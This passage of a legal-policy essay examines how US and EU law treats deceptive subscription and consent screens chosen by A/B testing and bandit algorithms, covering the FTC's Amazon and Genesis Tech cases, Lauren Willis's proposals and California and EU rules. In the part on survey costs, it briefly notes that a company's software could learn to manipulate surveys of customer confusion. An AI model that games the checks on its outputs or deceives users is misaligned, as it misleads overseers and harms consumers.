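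A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's broader cancellation rule on procedural grounds in July 2025, and the agency restarted the rulemaking in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *FTC shuts down $250 million subscription scam network*.

### Which remedies depend on knowledge

For decades, the FTC could get refunds for consumers without proving what the company knew. It asked federal courts for them under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows a court to issue a permanent injunction, an order to stop breaking the law. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender that a lower court had ordered to pay about $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court unanimously held that an injunction does not include refunds. The FTC then had to rely on other sections of the Act, and under several of them the company's state of mind matters.

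| Remedy | What the FTC must show about state of mind |
|---|---|
| Court order to stop a violation | Nothing |
| Refunds for violating ROSCA or an FTC rule (Section 19) | Nothing |
| Refunds for other deception, after an administrative order (Section 19) | A reasonable person would have known that the practice was dishonest or fraudulent |
| Civil penalty for violating ROSCA or an FTC rule | Actual or fairly implied knowledge that the practice was unfair or deceptive and that the law prohibited it |
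| Civil penalty for violating an existing FTC order | Nothing |
| Payment by an individual for the company's deception | Knowledge of the misrepresentation, reckless indifference to the truth, or deliberate avoidance of it |

The Third Circuit disregarded intent in *Regina* because the Act wasn't meant to punish, but a civil penalty does, so it seems fair to ask what the company knew. The knowledge requirement for refunds after an administrative order is harder to justify, because returning a customer's money isn't a punishment. The Fifth Circuit also made that route harder to use for deceptive advertising when it limited the FTC's administrative cases in *Intuit*.

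*AMG* therefore made ROSCA much more useful to the FTC. If a confusing screen sells a subscription, the agency can seek refunds without proving that anyone knew people were confused. It has to act quickly, though, because Section 19 normally covers only the previous three years. In Amazon's case, the FTC argued that it could go back further because the company had obstructed its investigation, and Chun left that question open.

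Amazon contested the penalty by arguing that it had not known it was violating ROSCA. The FTC had never told it that the screens were unlawful, and Amazon's employees testified that they thought the screens complied. This could have been a defense, because a company that reasonably misunderstands the law can avoid this kind of penalty. But knowledge can also be "fairly implied" if a reasonable person in the company's position would have known about the law and known that the conduct violated it. The FTC pointed out that it had told Amazon about the investigation in 2021, and that one of Amazon's early replies described its screens in language that closely followed the statute. Chun left this dispute for trial too.

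A company whose software picked the screen would find the same defense harder to make. Amazon could at least produce people who had considered the screens and thought them lawful. If nobody looked at a screen before customers saw it, nobody had formed a belief, reasonable or not, about whether it was lawful.

### The executives

The FTC also sued Lindsay, Ghani and Grandinetti personally. Courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes Seattle, ask whether the person took part in the unlawful practice or had authority to control it, and then whether they had one of the states of mind in the last row of the table. The FTC does not have to show that an executive intended to defraud anyone.

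Lindsay and Ghani argued that the FTC needed proof of "actual, subjective awareness" that the screens were deceptive. Chun rejected this. The two executives had run Prime for years and had repeatedly received reports of people joining by accident, and he gave little weight to their later testimony that they had not intended to break the law. If Amazon was liable, Lindsay was also liable from 2017 and Ghani from October 2019. Other people had created the screens, but an executive who controls an unlawful practice for years can be liable without having started it.

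Grandinetti's case was less clear. Amazon had required him to attend a March 2019 meeting about accidental sign-ups, where everyone had to read a document describing the problem. But about 30,000 people worked under him, and the Prime department did not report directly to him until 2021. Chun left Grandinetti's liability to the jury. Receiving a report is therefore strong evidence that an executive knew about a problem, but the executive's role still matters.

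### The same page in March and in June

A company can learn about a violation while it is under way. Suppose a company uses a program to test two sign-up pages for a $10 monthly membership, one of them with the swapped "yes" and "no" buttons. The program starts on March 1 and has selected the swapped page by March 15. By June 1, customers are regularly complaining that they never agreed to join. The company replaces the page on September 1.

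On March 1, nobody knows how visitors will react to either page. An experienced designer might have guessed that the swapped buttons would confuse people, but it would be hard to show that the company knew. But if the program may also move the price to a page after the card form, anyone who has read ROSCA can see before any customer arrives that this layout would violate it. A reasonable company would not let the program use that layout.

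By March 15, the company knows that sign-ups have risen from 12% of visitors to 27.2%. The number alone doesn't show why, but the new page moved a button, which gives people no new reason to want a membership. Confusion is therefore the most likely explanation for such a large increase. A court might find that the company should have known by this point that the page was confusing people, though the company would have a decent argument that a good test result is not a warning.

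By June 1 that argument is much weaker, because customers have told the company what went wrong. *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a September 2022 FTC staff report, advises a company to fix a design if it learns that the design works by creating false beliefs. Staff advice doesn't bind a court, but ignoring it would make a company look worse. California's privacy rules also specifically address designs that a business knows about and leaves uncorrected.

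The date matters because each improper charge is a separate violation. Chun relied on that point when he rejected Amazon's argument that the FTC had sued too late for penalties. By the same logic, a company might owe a penalty for the charges it made in June but not for those it made in March.

Suppose 10,000 people a month visit the site and, as in the earlier example, about 1,672 of them join by accident. Each pays $10 once and then cancels. From March through August, the company collects about $100,000 from them and could have to refund all of it. If it had the necessary knowledge only from June 1, penalties could cover about 5,000 charges. At $46,517 per violation, the maximum that applied to Credit Karma's order, the penalties could in theory reach $233 million. A judge would be unlikely to impose anything near that on such a company, since the Act requires courts to consider culpability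 and ability to pay. Still, the penalty could easily be many times larger than the refunds.

How many complaints are enough is a matter of judgment. As Amazon's witnesses suggested, any large business will hear from a few people who forgot they had signed up. Twenty complaints from 100,000 members may mean very little, but they would mean much more if they all came from people who had seen the same version of a page.

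### Genesis Tech: a warning without an experiment

The FTC can also allege knowledge without any internal research. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed on June 2, accused a group of companies doing business as Genesis Tech of selling deceptive subscriptions, including fitness apps, horoscopes and a program called Wisey for people with ADHD. Wisey's quiz allegedly told everyone who took it that they had at least some ADHD symptoms. People who hesitated at the payment page could spin a wheel for a discount, and it always landed on the largest one. A one-month plan cost $19.99, then renewed at $59.99 a month, and the renewal term appeared in small gray type on a gray background.

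The FTC relied on frequent customer complaints and on warnings from outside companies. PayPal, for instance, had notified one of the individual defendants that it was limiting an account because customers had disputed too many charges. The FTC did not allege A/B testing, though a wheel that always produces the same result is unlikely to be an accident. It sought refunds under Section 19 rather than civil penalties. Those refunds do not require the companies to have known about the unlawful practices, but the FTC also alleged that each of the eight individuals did know. The FTC announced that a court had temporarily halted the business at its request.

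The complaint also shows how a company can make its warning signs less reliable. Lumi, a fashion service in the group, allegedly offered some customers quick refunds if they withdrew their disputes with PayPal. This lowered the dispute rate that PayPal used to detect fraud. A program that treated a low dispute rate as a sign of a good screen would then rate some screens too highly.

### When nobody reads the dashboard

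Suppose the company with the swapped buttons had a dashboard showing that 60% of people who joined through the winning page asked for refunds, compared with 5% for the other page, but nobody opened it. Actual knowledge would be hard to prove, because a company generally knows things through its employees, and no employee knew the refund rates.

Fairly implied knowledge seems easier to establish. It depends on what a reasonable person would have known in the company's circumstances, which include a dashboard the company built for this purpose. A company would struggle to argue that a reasonable business collects refund rates for every page and never looks at them. But if the dashboard showed only sign-ups, the company could say that reading it would not have revealed any confusion. Amazon's case doesn't settle whether dashboard data alone is enough, because its employees wrote memos about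 the problem and sent them to the people in charge.

Individual managers have more protection. A manager who skips a routine report may be careless without being recklessly indifferent to the truth. But the Ninth Circuit's test does cover a manager who suspects that customers are joining by accident and has the refund column removed to avoid finding out, because that manager is deliberately avoiding the truth.

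Companies may still have some incentive not to investigate why sign-ups rose. If the company in the example has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, and must refund only what it took, it keeps three-quarters of the money on average. Refunds alone won't make it investigate. The threat of a penalty might, but only if courts expect a reasonable company to find out why its sign-ups rose. If courts take ordinary business practice as the standard, and most businesses track only conversion rates, a company could ignore its customers' confusion and still look reasonable.

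Checking whether screens mislead customers is risky mainly for a company that then leaves them unchanged. Amazon's surveys and memos became some of the FTC's best evidence because, according to the FTC, executives read them and kept the screens. A company that discovered the problem on March 20 and fixed it on March 25 would have at most a few days of knowing violations. It might still owe refunds for the earlier charges, but it would have owed those even if it had never checked.

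The incentive not to look is stronger when a company sells a one-time purchase. If the swapped buttons sold a single $10 product, ROSCA would not apply. The FTC could get an order to stop the practice, but unless the company had violated some other rule, refunds under Section 19 would require an administrative order and then proof that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. Keeping the page after months of complaints might well meet that standard. The standard is much harder to apply to a page that a program chose and nobody examined, so the company that never looked could have the best chance of keeping the money in an FTC case.

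## Lauren Willis's proposal for screens tailored by machines

A company that lets software pick its screens may be hard to sue even when its state of mind doesn't matter. The FTC still has to identify a screen and show how people understood it, and both are difficult when software shows different customers different screens and keeps changing them. *Deception by Design*, Willis's 2020 article, predicted that profit-seeking algorithms would deceive people, and it warns that this technology "threatens to immunize deception" from the laws against it. Willis wants courts to start with what a company's customers believe instead of what its screens look like.

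### Why an effect test leaves a problem of proof

Plaintiffs don't have to prove intent, but they often use it as evidence, as the FTC did against Credit Karma. Willis points out that with automated design, there may be no memo showing intent because nobody intended to mislead anyone.

Another difficulty is that software designs for what Willis calls "ever-narrowing and increasingly unintuitive segments" of the public. It might select a layout because it works well on people who visit after 11 p.m. on an old phone and returned something last month. Hacker (2023), in *Manipulation by algorithms*, warns that machine learning can help sellers exploit weaknesses they discover by analyzing data, and some of those weaknesses may not have a name. A judge can imagine how a reasonable shopper would take an ordinary advertisement but won't know how a reasonable member of the late-night group reads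 a screen, and a marketing expert may not know either.

Testing the layout on ordinary survey participants could badly understate its effect. Suppose it misleads 40% of the late-night group, which makes up 2% of the public, and 5% of everyone else. It would then mislead only 5.7% of a representative sample, although it misleads 40% of the people who get it. Researchers can sometimes recruit the right group. *SusBench* (2025), a study of whether dark patterns mislead AI agents, cites an experiment by Koh and Seah in which countdown timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older consumers. The late-night group would be harder to find than older people, particularly if nobody knows what its members have in common.

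Even surveying the right people wouldn't be enough, because the software also chooses when to show them the screen. Someone rushing to buy a train ticket may miss a preselected box that they would notice in a survey. Willis calls the problem of surveying the wrong people a lack of "population validity" and the problem of surveying them under the wrong conditions a lack of "ecological validity."

Willis's obstacles matter little when every version contains the same plainly false sentence, such as "You're pre-approved," and they don't matter when the order of the screens breaks the law by itself, as it did in the Amazon and Doxo cases. They are most serious when a layout misleads people without stating anything false, and misleads some people much more than others.

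### Testing a thousand variants

The number of variants is also an obstacle. A survey of 400 people can estimate a percentage to within about five points. Testing 1,000 variants this way would take 400,000 people, even without control groups. That is about 660 times as many as the FTC's expert surveyed in the TurboTax case.

Testing a random sample would be cheaper but could miss the misleading variants. If ten of the 1,000 are misleading and the FTC tests 50, it would need 20,000 people and still have about a 60% chance of missing all ten. Willis concludes that testing even a statistically representative sample would be impracticable.

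That seems too pessimistic for some systems. A bandit algorithm sends most traffic to the few variants that perform best. If the ten most popular variants account for 90% of visits, the FTC can test those ten with 4,000 people.

Many variants are also combinations of the same parts. If a program makes its 1,000 variants from ten headlines, ten button layouts and ten colors, researchers could show each variant to only four people, again 4,000 in total, and each headline, layout and color would have 400 viewers. The researchers could see whether the swapped buttons confused people on average across the headlines and colors, but they could miss confusion that depends on a particular combination. For example, gray text is usually readable on white but harder to read on gray, and the FTC alleged that Genesis Tech put gray text on gray.

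Neither shortcut helps much when software tailors the screen to each person and few people see any one variant. A program that detects dark patterns could scan every variant, but detecting a preselected box does not show that it misled anyone. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026) examines what regulators think of such tools.

### Four percent of customers or forty percent of viewers

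Personalization also makes it unclear whether a significant minority should be calculated from all customers or only from those who saw the misleading screen. If a site shows a misleading variant to 10% of its customers and the variant misleads 40% of those who see it, it misleads 4% of all customers. The shares that were enough in the older cases are above 4% but far below 40%.

The 40% figure seems to be the right one. In the Danish pastry decision, which the FTC quotes in the Statement, the Commission asked about the "class of persons to whom the representation is addressed." The company did not address this variant to the other 900,000 customers, and it could not have misled them. Counting them would also let a company escape by dividing its deception into small enough pieces:

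| | One misleading variant | Ten different misleading variants |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who see each one | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Customers each one misleads | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of its own viewers | 40% | 40% |
| Share of all customers | 4% | 4% |
| Total misled | 40,000 | 400,000 |

In the last column, the company misleads 40% of its customers, but no single variant misleads more than 4% of them.

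Counting by variant can also be unreliable when each variant has few viewers. Suppose 1,000 variants have 20 viewers each, and every variant has the same 5% chance of misleading a viewer. By chance alone, about 16 variants will mislead at least four viewers, or 20%. A regulator who searched the company's records for the worst variants would find those 16 and could wrongly blame their design. The sensible solution is to combine variants that share the disputed feature and retest the suspicious ones on new people.

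### Whether an algorithm "targets" the people it finds

Under the Statement, when a practice is aimed at a particular group, the Commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. Its examples are children, the elderly and the terminally ill, the last of whom might be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about a cure. A footnote adds that whether a group counts as a special audience depends on the facts.

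A company could argue that it never targeted anyone, because its program found the late-night group without instructions to look for it. But the Statement applies the rule when a practice "affects or is directed primarily to" a group, and a practice can affect a group that nobody chose. Elsewhere the Statement uses only the word "targeted," which fits the company's argument better. Even so, a company that uses software to find the most responsive customers is targeting, in the ordinary sense of the word, whoever the software finds.

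A "reasonable member" is harder to define when the group consists of people who make the same mistake. Suppose a program identifies the few people who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark and shows only them an ad for Danish pastry made in Ohio. Everyone in the audience has the false belief, so it is the ordinary reading within the group. If that were enough to make it reasonable, any misreading would become reasonable once an algorithm had selected the people who make it.

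A court could avoid this by defining the group without referring to the mistake, for instance as people who visit late at night on old phones, and then asking whether the misreading is reasonable in their circumstances. The pastry ad would then probably remain lawful, because nothing about the customers' circumstances makes their reading more reasonable. That result is a little uncomfortable, since the program picked them for their error. Willis's idea of treating the exploitation of confusion as unfair fits this case better than deception law does.

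The rule can also help companies. The Commission would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. A company whose software shows a technical claim only to experts could therefore argue that the claim should be judged by what experts know, if it has records of who saw it.

### Variants that exist only during a test

Suppose a company tests the swapped buttons on 2,000 visitors for two days, 400 press the wrong button, and the company then drops the design. The Statement sets no minimum duration and makes no exception for experiments. The visitors were real customers, and those who joined by accident were as confused as they would have been after a full launch.

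In practice the FTC would have little reason to sue, because the design is gone and Section 13(b) lets the agency seek an injunction only against someone who is violating the law or is about to. The case for suing is stronger when the testing never stops. A site with 10 million visits a year might send 20% of them to experimental variants. If a tenth of those 2 million visits go to variants that mislead 40% of their viewers, the site misleads people on 80,000 visits a year, even if no misleading variant lasts a week.

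The Commission looks at a company's whole "course of dealing," so it could treat the testing program as the practice and seek an order against it. It would still want to calculate percentages by variant, because those 80,000 visits are only 4% of the total in the experiments. A company could reduce the harm by writing to everyone who joined during a test and asking them to confirm.

### Two ways to start from customers' beliefs

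Willis's first proposal is that when customers have false beliefs about facts material to a transaction, including whether they have made one, courts should presume that the business that benefited caused those beliefs. The business could rebut this presumption by showing that the beliefs came from an independent source.

The plaintiff would no longer have to identify which screen misled people. In the swapped-button example, the FTC could survey 400 new subscribers and ask whether they had meant to join. It would find that about 65% had not, and it would need the same number of people if the company had used 1,000 layouts instead of one. The survey would miss visitors who wanted to join the list but declined by mistake, because they never became subscribers.

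The presumption would also have partly solved the FTC's problem in the TurboTax case, where its survey had no control group. Intuit would have had to show that people got the idea of free filing from somewhere else. But Willis's presumption covers only people who are still mistaken when they transact, and many TurboTax customers must have learned the price before paying. For them, the FTC would still need the rule about misleading first contacts.

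Willis's second proposal is that the law treat profiting from customers' confusion as an unfair practice, whatever caused the confusion. A seller would not be able to defend itself by showing that the confusion had an independent source. Willis reasons that sales to confused customers undermine fair competition and consumer protection even if the seller didn't confuse them.

The unfairness rule is a much bigger change than the presumption. According to *False Advertising Law*, an advertiser's duty to consumers is to avoid causing them false beliefs. The presumption keeps that duty and makes a breach easier to prove, while the unfairness rule creates a new duty not to profit from a mistake that someone else caused.

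The unfairness rule would not cover everything, because the current test requires substantial injury. People who join a $10 membership by accident lose money, but people who join a free mailing list mostly lose a little time. Leszczyńska argues in *Public Perception and Unfair Trade Practices in the Digital Era* that the law should stop requiring tangible harm when a marketing strategy seriously threatens consumers' autonomy. Until the law changes, deception law is probably the way to deal with the mailing list.

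### Profit with a limit on false beliefs

Willis expects either change to make companies design for accurate beliefs and "optimize profit within that constraint." For each screen *s*, let *P*(*s*) be the profit and *F*(*s*) the share of new customers with a material false belief. An ordinary program chooses the screen with the highest *P*(*s*). A program that complies with Willis's proposal would solve a slightly different problem, where *L* is the largest share of mistaken customers the company will accept:

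choose *s* to maximize *P*(*s*), subject to *F*(*s*) ≤ *L*

The first and last rows below use the paid membership from the earlier example, where 40% of accidental members get refunds. The middle row is a new, invented screen whose summary of benefits a few people misread.

| Screen | Profit per 1,000 visitors | New members with a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Clear buttons | $4,800 | 0% |
| Clear buttons and a summary of benefits | $4,850 | 2% |
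| Swapped buttons | $4,896 | 65% |

The program picks the swapped buttons when it has no limit, but under a 5% limit it picks the screen with the summary, and the company gives up less than 1% of its profit.

The limit has to apply to each group of customers as well as to the average. A company with an overall limit of 5% could still use the variant that misled 40% of a tenth of its customers, because that comes to only 4% overall. A survey of all its customers would miss the problem for the same reason. The company can avoid this by recording which variant each person saw and calculating *F* separately for each large group.

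A variant that breaks the limit can also pass the survey by chance. Suppose 20 variants each mislead 8% of customers, and the company surveys 100 customers about each one. Each variant has about an 18% chance of scoring 5% or less, so there is about a 98% chance that at least one will pass. The program will then use a variant that breaks the limit, although nobody tried to cheat. The company should therefore survey a new group of customers about the winning variant before relying on the result.

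Someone also has to choose *L* and decide which beliefs to ask about. If the survey asks only whether people know the price, the program can still use screens that confuse them about how to cancel. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) discusses the value judgments in setting up problems like this one.

Willis also considers "micro-targeting for good" and limits on what machines may control. For example, a program that can identify the people most likely to misread a screen could show them the clearest version, and a company could keep the price and the "no" button out of the program's control.

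### Beliefs that customers bring with them

The unfairness rule is hardest to defend when customers were mistaken before they arrived. Suppose a fifth of people who buy sea salt wrongly believe it has much less sodium than table salt. A shop that sells it in a plain jar profits from their mistake, but calling the shop unfair for not correcting them seems harsh, since almost every product has customers who misunderstand it.

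Existing law can reach a seller who encourages the mistake. Taha (2019), in *Exploiting Pre-Existing Beliefs*, argues that it is deceptive to highlight a feature that people wrongly think makes a product better, because doing so implies that they are right. It can even mislead people who had no opinion before. This matters for automated design because a program might select "SEA SALT" in large letters because it sells more jars, without anyone knowing why it does. Taha thinks that a disclaimer is often not enough and that regulators should often prohibit highlighting the feature.

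Silence can also be deceptive. In its 1964 cigarette rule, the Commission said that a product's appearance or intended use can create a false impression, and that the seller is responsible if it doesn't take adequate steps to correct it. But the Commission wants evidence when the impression isn't obvious. It dismissed a complaint against Leonard Porter, who sold unmarked crafts in Alaska, because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand.

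Willis's rule therefore adds most when the seller neither caused nor encouraged the mistake. A reasonable limit would depend on how easily the seller could have corrected it. A website can tell people at checkout that they are starting a subscription, at almost no cost, but a grocer can't interview everyone who buys salt. The existing unfairness test allows for this distinction.

### The cost and reliability of surveys

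A survey of 400 people costs about the same for a small shop as for Amazon. At a hypothetical $10 a person, it would cost $4,000, which is negligible for Amazon but 8% of a small shop's annual profit of $50,000. The shop may also have fewer than 400 customers to survey.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because the plaintiff, not the shop, would have to produce the first survey. A shop with a single checkout page could also still defend itself by showing the page to the judge. If it uses a standard page from an e-commerce platform, the platform could test that page once for thousands of shops. Companies might one day test pages cheaply on software agents, but a company would first have to show that the agents make the same mistakes as its customers.

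Companies could also manipulate the surveys. A company might send customers a reminder just before asking whether they know they have subscribed, or delay the survey until most accidental subscribers have canceled. Its software could learn to do this if the company trained it to improve survey results. An outside auditor who chose the questions, timing and customers would make cheating harder. *Curriculum Vitae for Lauren E. Willis* (2024) lists a 2018 report on "customer confusion audits" that Willis, Manoj Hastak and Jennifer King wrote for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission.

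### Could courts adopt it without new legislation?

Willis believes they could. The presumption has the better chance, because courts already use similar ones. In *FTC v. Figgie International* (1993), the Ninth Circuit presumed that buyers had relied on a seller's misrepresentations once the FTC proved that the misrepresentations were material and widespread and that people had bought the product. But Willis's presumption is a bigger step, because it infers from buyers' beliefs that the seller did something to cause them, while the one in *Figgie* infers the effect of a misrepresentation that has already been proven.

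The inference is very strong for some beliefs. If hundreds of people don't know they have joined a service, the sign-up page is almost certainly responsible. The inference is weaker for a general belief, such as that tax software is free. Courts might therefore accept the presumption for accidental purchases and reject it elsewhere. The presumption might also accomplish less than Willis hopes, because under the usual federal rule it only requires the other side to produce some evidence, and the plaintiff still has to persuade the judge or jury.

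The unfairness rule faces a more direct obstacle in the FTC Act, which since 1994 has required that an unfair practice itself cause the injury or be likely to. Willis could answer that charging a confused customer is a practice and that the lost money is the injury. That answer works well for people who didn't know they were buying anything, but less well for the sea salt customers, who paid the stated price and got what they ordered.

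Willis said in Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?* that courts would be "very receptive" to unfairness arguments against hard-to-cancel subscriptions, because "every judge in the country has been annoyed by this personally." She is probably right, but in those cases the company itself creates the obstacle.

No court or agency appears to have adopted either proposal. The FTC has heard Willis's views. Its *Dark Patterns Workshop Agenda* lists Willis on the final panel of an April 2021 event, and the agency asked for public comments on A/B testing and machine learning. But JD Supra's *FTC Workshop Signals Increased Regulatory Focus on Dark Patterns* (2021) reports that Daniel Kaufman, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, would not commit the agency to new rules or guidance. In the Amazon and Doxo cases, the FTC used surveys of customers' beliefs, as Willis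 would want, but it also relied on particular screens and didn't ask for a presumption.

In a 2024 article that cites Willis, Dickinson accepts part of her diagnosis and describes "user-interface shapeshifters," companies whose varied and quickly changing screens make it hard for customers to sue as a group. But Dickinson thinks online deception "demands no new substantive law," only better enforcement. The FTC pursues a few dozen cases a year out of hundreds of thousands of reports of online fraud, so Dickinson would leave ordinary cases to private lawsuits and have the agency concentrate on companies that private plaintiffs can't reach, including the shapeshifters. That would give the FTC more time for the hardest cases, but the agency would still have to prove what thousands of different screens led people to believe.

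## California and the European Union: laws that name effect in their text

Dickinson thinks online deception needs no new substantive law, but California and the European Union have written some. Their laws cover designs that create false beliefs or impair a choice in other ways, and most apply even when nobody intended the harmful effect. What a company knew or could foresee still matters at several points, some of which are important when software picked the screen.

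### California: effect, and what the company knows

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people rights over their personal information, such as the right to stop a business from selling it. It defines a dark pattern as a user interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice." An agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent.

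Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's implementing regulations (CPPA, 2026), in force since January 1, a business's intent is "not determinative" but is "a factor to be considered." If a business did not intend the effect but "knows of and does not remedy" it, the interface is still a dark pattern.

The law is harder to apply to the period before the company finds out. Suppose a program has shown people a confusing consent screen for two months and nobody at the company has noticed. The company could argue that an unintended effect counts only once the business knows about it, because the sentence about knowledge would be pointless if effect alone were enough.

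This sentence is probably better read as ruling out an excuse. The same paragraph begins by defining any interface that has the effect as a dark pattern, and neither that definition nor the statute's mentions knowledge. The CPPA's *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024), an enforcement advisory, summarizes the rule as "effect, not intent." It also applies the rule to interfaces that a business deploys through service providers, so buying the software from a vendor would be a poor defense. But the agency cautions that its advisories do not interpret the law, and a court could still side with the company.

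One example in the regulations closely resembles the swapped buttons. A business consistently offers "Yes" and then "No," but reverses the order when it asks for something the consumer would not expect. The regulations classify this as confusing, so the agency has a strong case without a survey. The regulations also treat a choice as unequal if the "yes" button is larger or more eye-catching than the "no" button. A company can correct the order, size and color of its buttons before anyone visits the site.

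These rules apply only to privacy requests and to consent for the use of personal information. Whether they cover the mailing list depends on how the company got the email addresses. In another example from the regulations, people who give a phone number to verify their identity probably don't expect marketing calls. By the same reasoning, a site that collected email addresses for logins would need consent to send newsletters, and the swapped buttons would not produce valid consent. The rules probably don't cover a visitor who types in an address just to get the newsletter.

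Losing consent could cost a company more than paying refunds. The company can't tell which subscribers meant to join, so its safest course is to ask all of them for consent again, which eliminates the gain from the experiment.

The regulations also require businesses to test their methods to make sure they work and "do not undermine the consumer's choice to submit the request." An A/B test that counts consents can't show this, but a test that gives users a goal, like the one by Kugler and colleagues, could. The federal rules on refunds and penalties can give businesses an incentive to avoid learning how their designs affect users, and a duty to test weakens that incentive.

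Intent does affect the penalty. Knowledgelib's *CCPA/CPRA Compliance Requirements for 2026* lists $2,500 for each unintentional violation and $7,500 for each intentional one, counted per affected consumer.

The agency's first cases have mostly involved simpler problems than confusing layouts. In March 2025 it fined Honda $632,500, partly because people could accept tracking cookies in one step but needed two to refuse them. The agency could show this by counting the steps, without finding out what visitors believed.

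Two months later the agency fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder about $345,000, partly because the retailer's opt-out tool had not worked for 40 days. The retailer had relied on an outside vendor's software, but the agency said the retailer would have known about the problem if it had been monitoring its website. The tool was broken rather than misleading, but the agency could make the same argument against a company that never checks what its bandit algorithm has selected.

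Privacy World (2025) reports that the agency approved a $1.35 million settlement with the retailer Tractor Supply in September 2025 and had hundreds of investigations and enforcement actions in progress.

### The DETOUR Act: permission to experiment

The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act, a bill in Congress, uses nearly the same definition as California but adds the word "purpose." Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer first introduced it in 2019. It would bar online services with more than 100 million users from designing an interface with the "purpose or substantial effect" of impairing users' choices in order to get their consent or data. Either purpose or effect would be enough, so a company could violate it by trying to trick people and failing, or by tricking them unintentionally.

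The bill would also bar a covered service from dividing its users into groups for behavioral or psychological experiments without each user's informed consent. The service would have to disclose its experiments regularly and set up an independent board to review them.

The consent rule would protect people who see a misleading variant during a short test, which a regulator has little reason to pursue. But read broadly, it would cover even a test of two shades of blue, or one meant to find out whether a screen confuses people. The bill would make testing harder, although California requires companies to test their consent screens.

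Consent could also bias the results, since people who agree to join an experiment may read screens more carefully than others. Because a bandit algorithm never stops experimenting, the service would need permission from every user in the experiment.

### Europe's general rule on unfair practices

The closest European counterpart to Section 5 is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which every member state has put into its own law. A practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Courts can order a trader to stop without proof that it acted intentionally or even carelessly. In its 2021 guidance on the Directive, the European Commission said that a dark pattern can also breach the Directive without any intention on the trader's part.

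In a 2015 case, the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule to the Hungarian cable company UPC, which had told a customer the wrong end date for his contract. As a result, he paid two providers at once. The Court held that it did not matter that the error was unintentional or that it affected only one customer. The FTC, by contrast, looks for whether a practice misleads a significant minority of consumers.

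In another respect, the European test may be harder to meet. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) quotes the definition of the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect." Judges can apply this test using their own judgment instead of a survey, because it is not statistical. If 20% of visitors press the wrong button, a judge might still conclude from the 80% who press the right one that an observant person reads the labels first.

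But the Court of Justice held in 2024 that even an average consumer can be subject to cognitive biases. That should make it easier to challenge the swapped buttons, which exploit a habit.

The Directive also covers only decisions connected with a product. Signing up for a paid membership clearly qualifies, but it is less certain that joining a free mailing list does.

National authorities enforce the Directive, sometimes with large fines. In July 2025, France's consumer authority fined the fashion retailer Shein €40 million, mainly over misleading discounts.

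### The Digital Services Act and its gap

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act seems to fit dark patterns better. It prohibits online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Recital 67, part of the Act's official introduction, describes dark patterns as practices that materially distort or impair that ability, either on purpose or in effect.

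But Article 25 would rarely apply to the swapped buttons. It excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or by the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The Directive covers the buttons if they sell a membership, and the GDPR covers them if they ask for permission to use an email address. Article 25 also applies only to online platforms, and a shop that sells only its own goods is not one.

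The Commission has therefore used Article 25 mostly where nobody is buying anything or agreeing to share data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. One of the three violations concerned the blue checkmark, which users took as a sign that X had verified an account, although anyone could pay for one. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in their tools for reporting illegal content.

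### The AI Act: an effect test with a high threshold

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

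The word "effect" in this article suggests that the distortion can be unintended, but "purposefully" suggests that someone has to intend the technique. A company whose program found the swapped buttons by itself would rely on "purposefully" in its defense.

The Commission's February 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, weaken this defense. Under the guidelines, the ban can still apply when a system learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from feedback, without any human intending it. According to a recital in the Act, nobody needs to have intended the harm either. The company would also have trouble arguing that its design is not "deceptive," since people who press the wrong button have a false belief about what they are agreeing to.

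The harm condition is a much better defense. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and under the guidelines its significance depends on factors such as how severe it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. An unwanted newsletter or a single $10 charge falls far short. The article also mentions harm to a group, so a regulator might try to add up small charges across thousands of people, though that would be an ambitious argument. The ban is a better fit for a program that learns to push people with gambling problems into larger bets.

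The company could also deny that it used an AI system. A plain A/B test whose results an employee reads at the end probably isn't one. A bandit algorithm is more likely to count as one, and software that writes and personalizes the screens is even more likely to.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would apply directly in every member state. The act would keep the Directive's substance and add new rules on dark patterns, addictive design and other practices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

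Article 10 would prohibit interfaces designed or operated "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise to materially distort their economic behavior. It has no purpose requirement. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would apply to every trader with an online interface, which would close the gap in the Digital Services Act. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border violations.

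As summarized in *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), the rule on addictive features would require services to let users turn off features that are "designed, or reasonably foreseen," to encourage compulsive use. The foreseeability standard suits automated design well, because an engineer who tells a program to maximize time spent in an app may not know which features it will select, but can easily foresee that some will make the app hard to put down.

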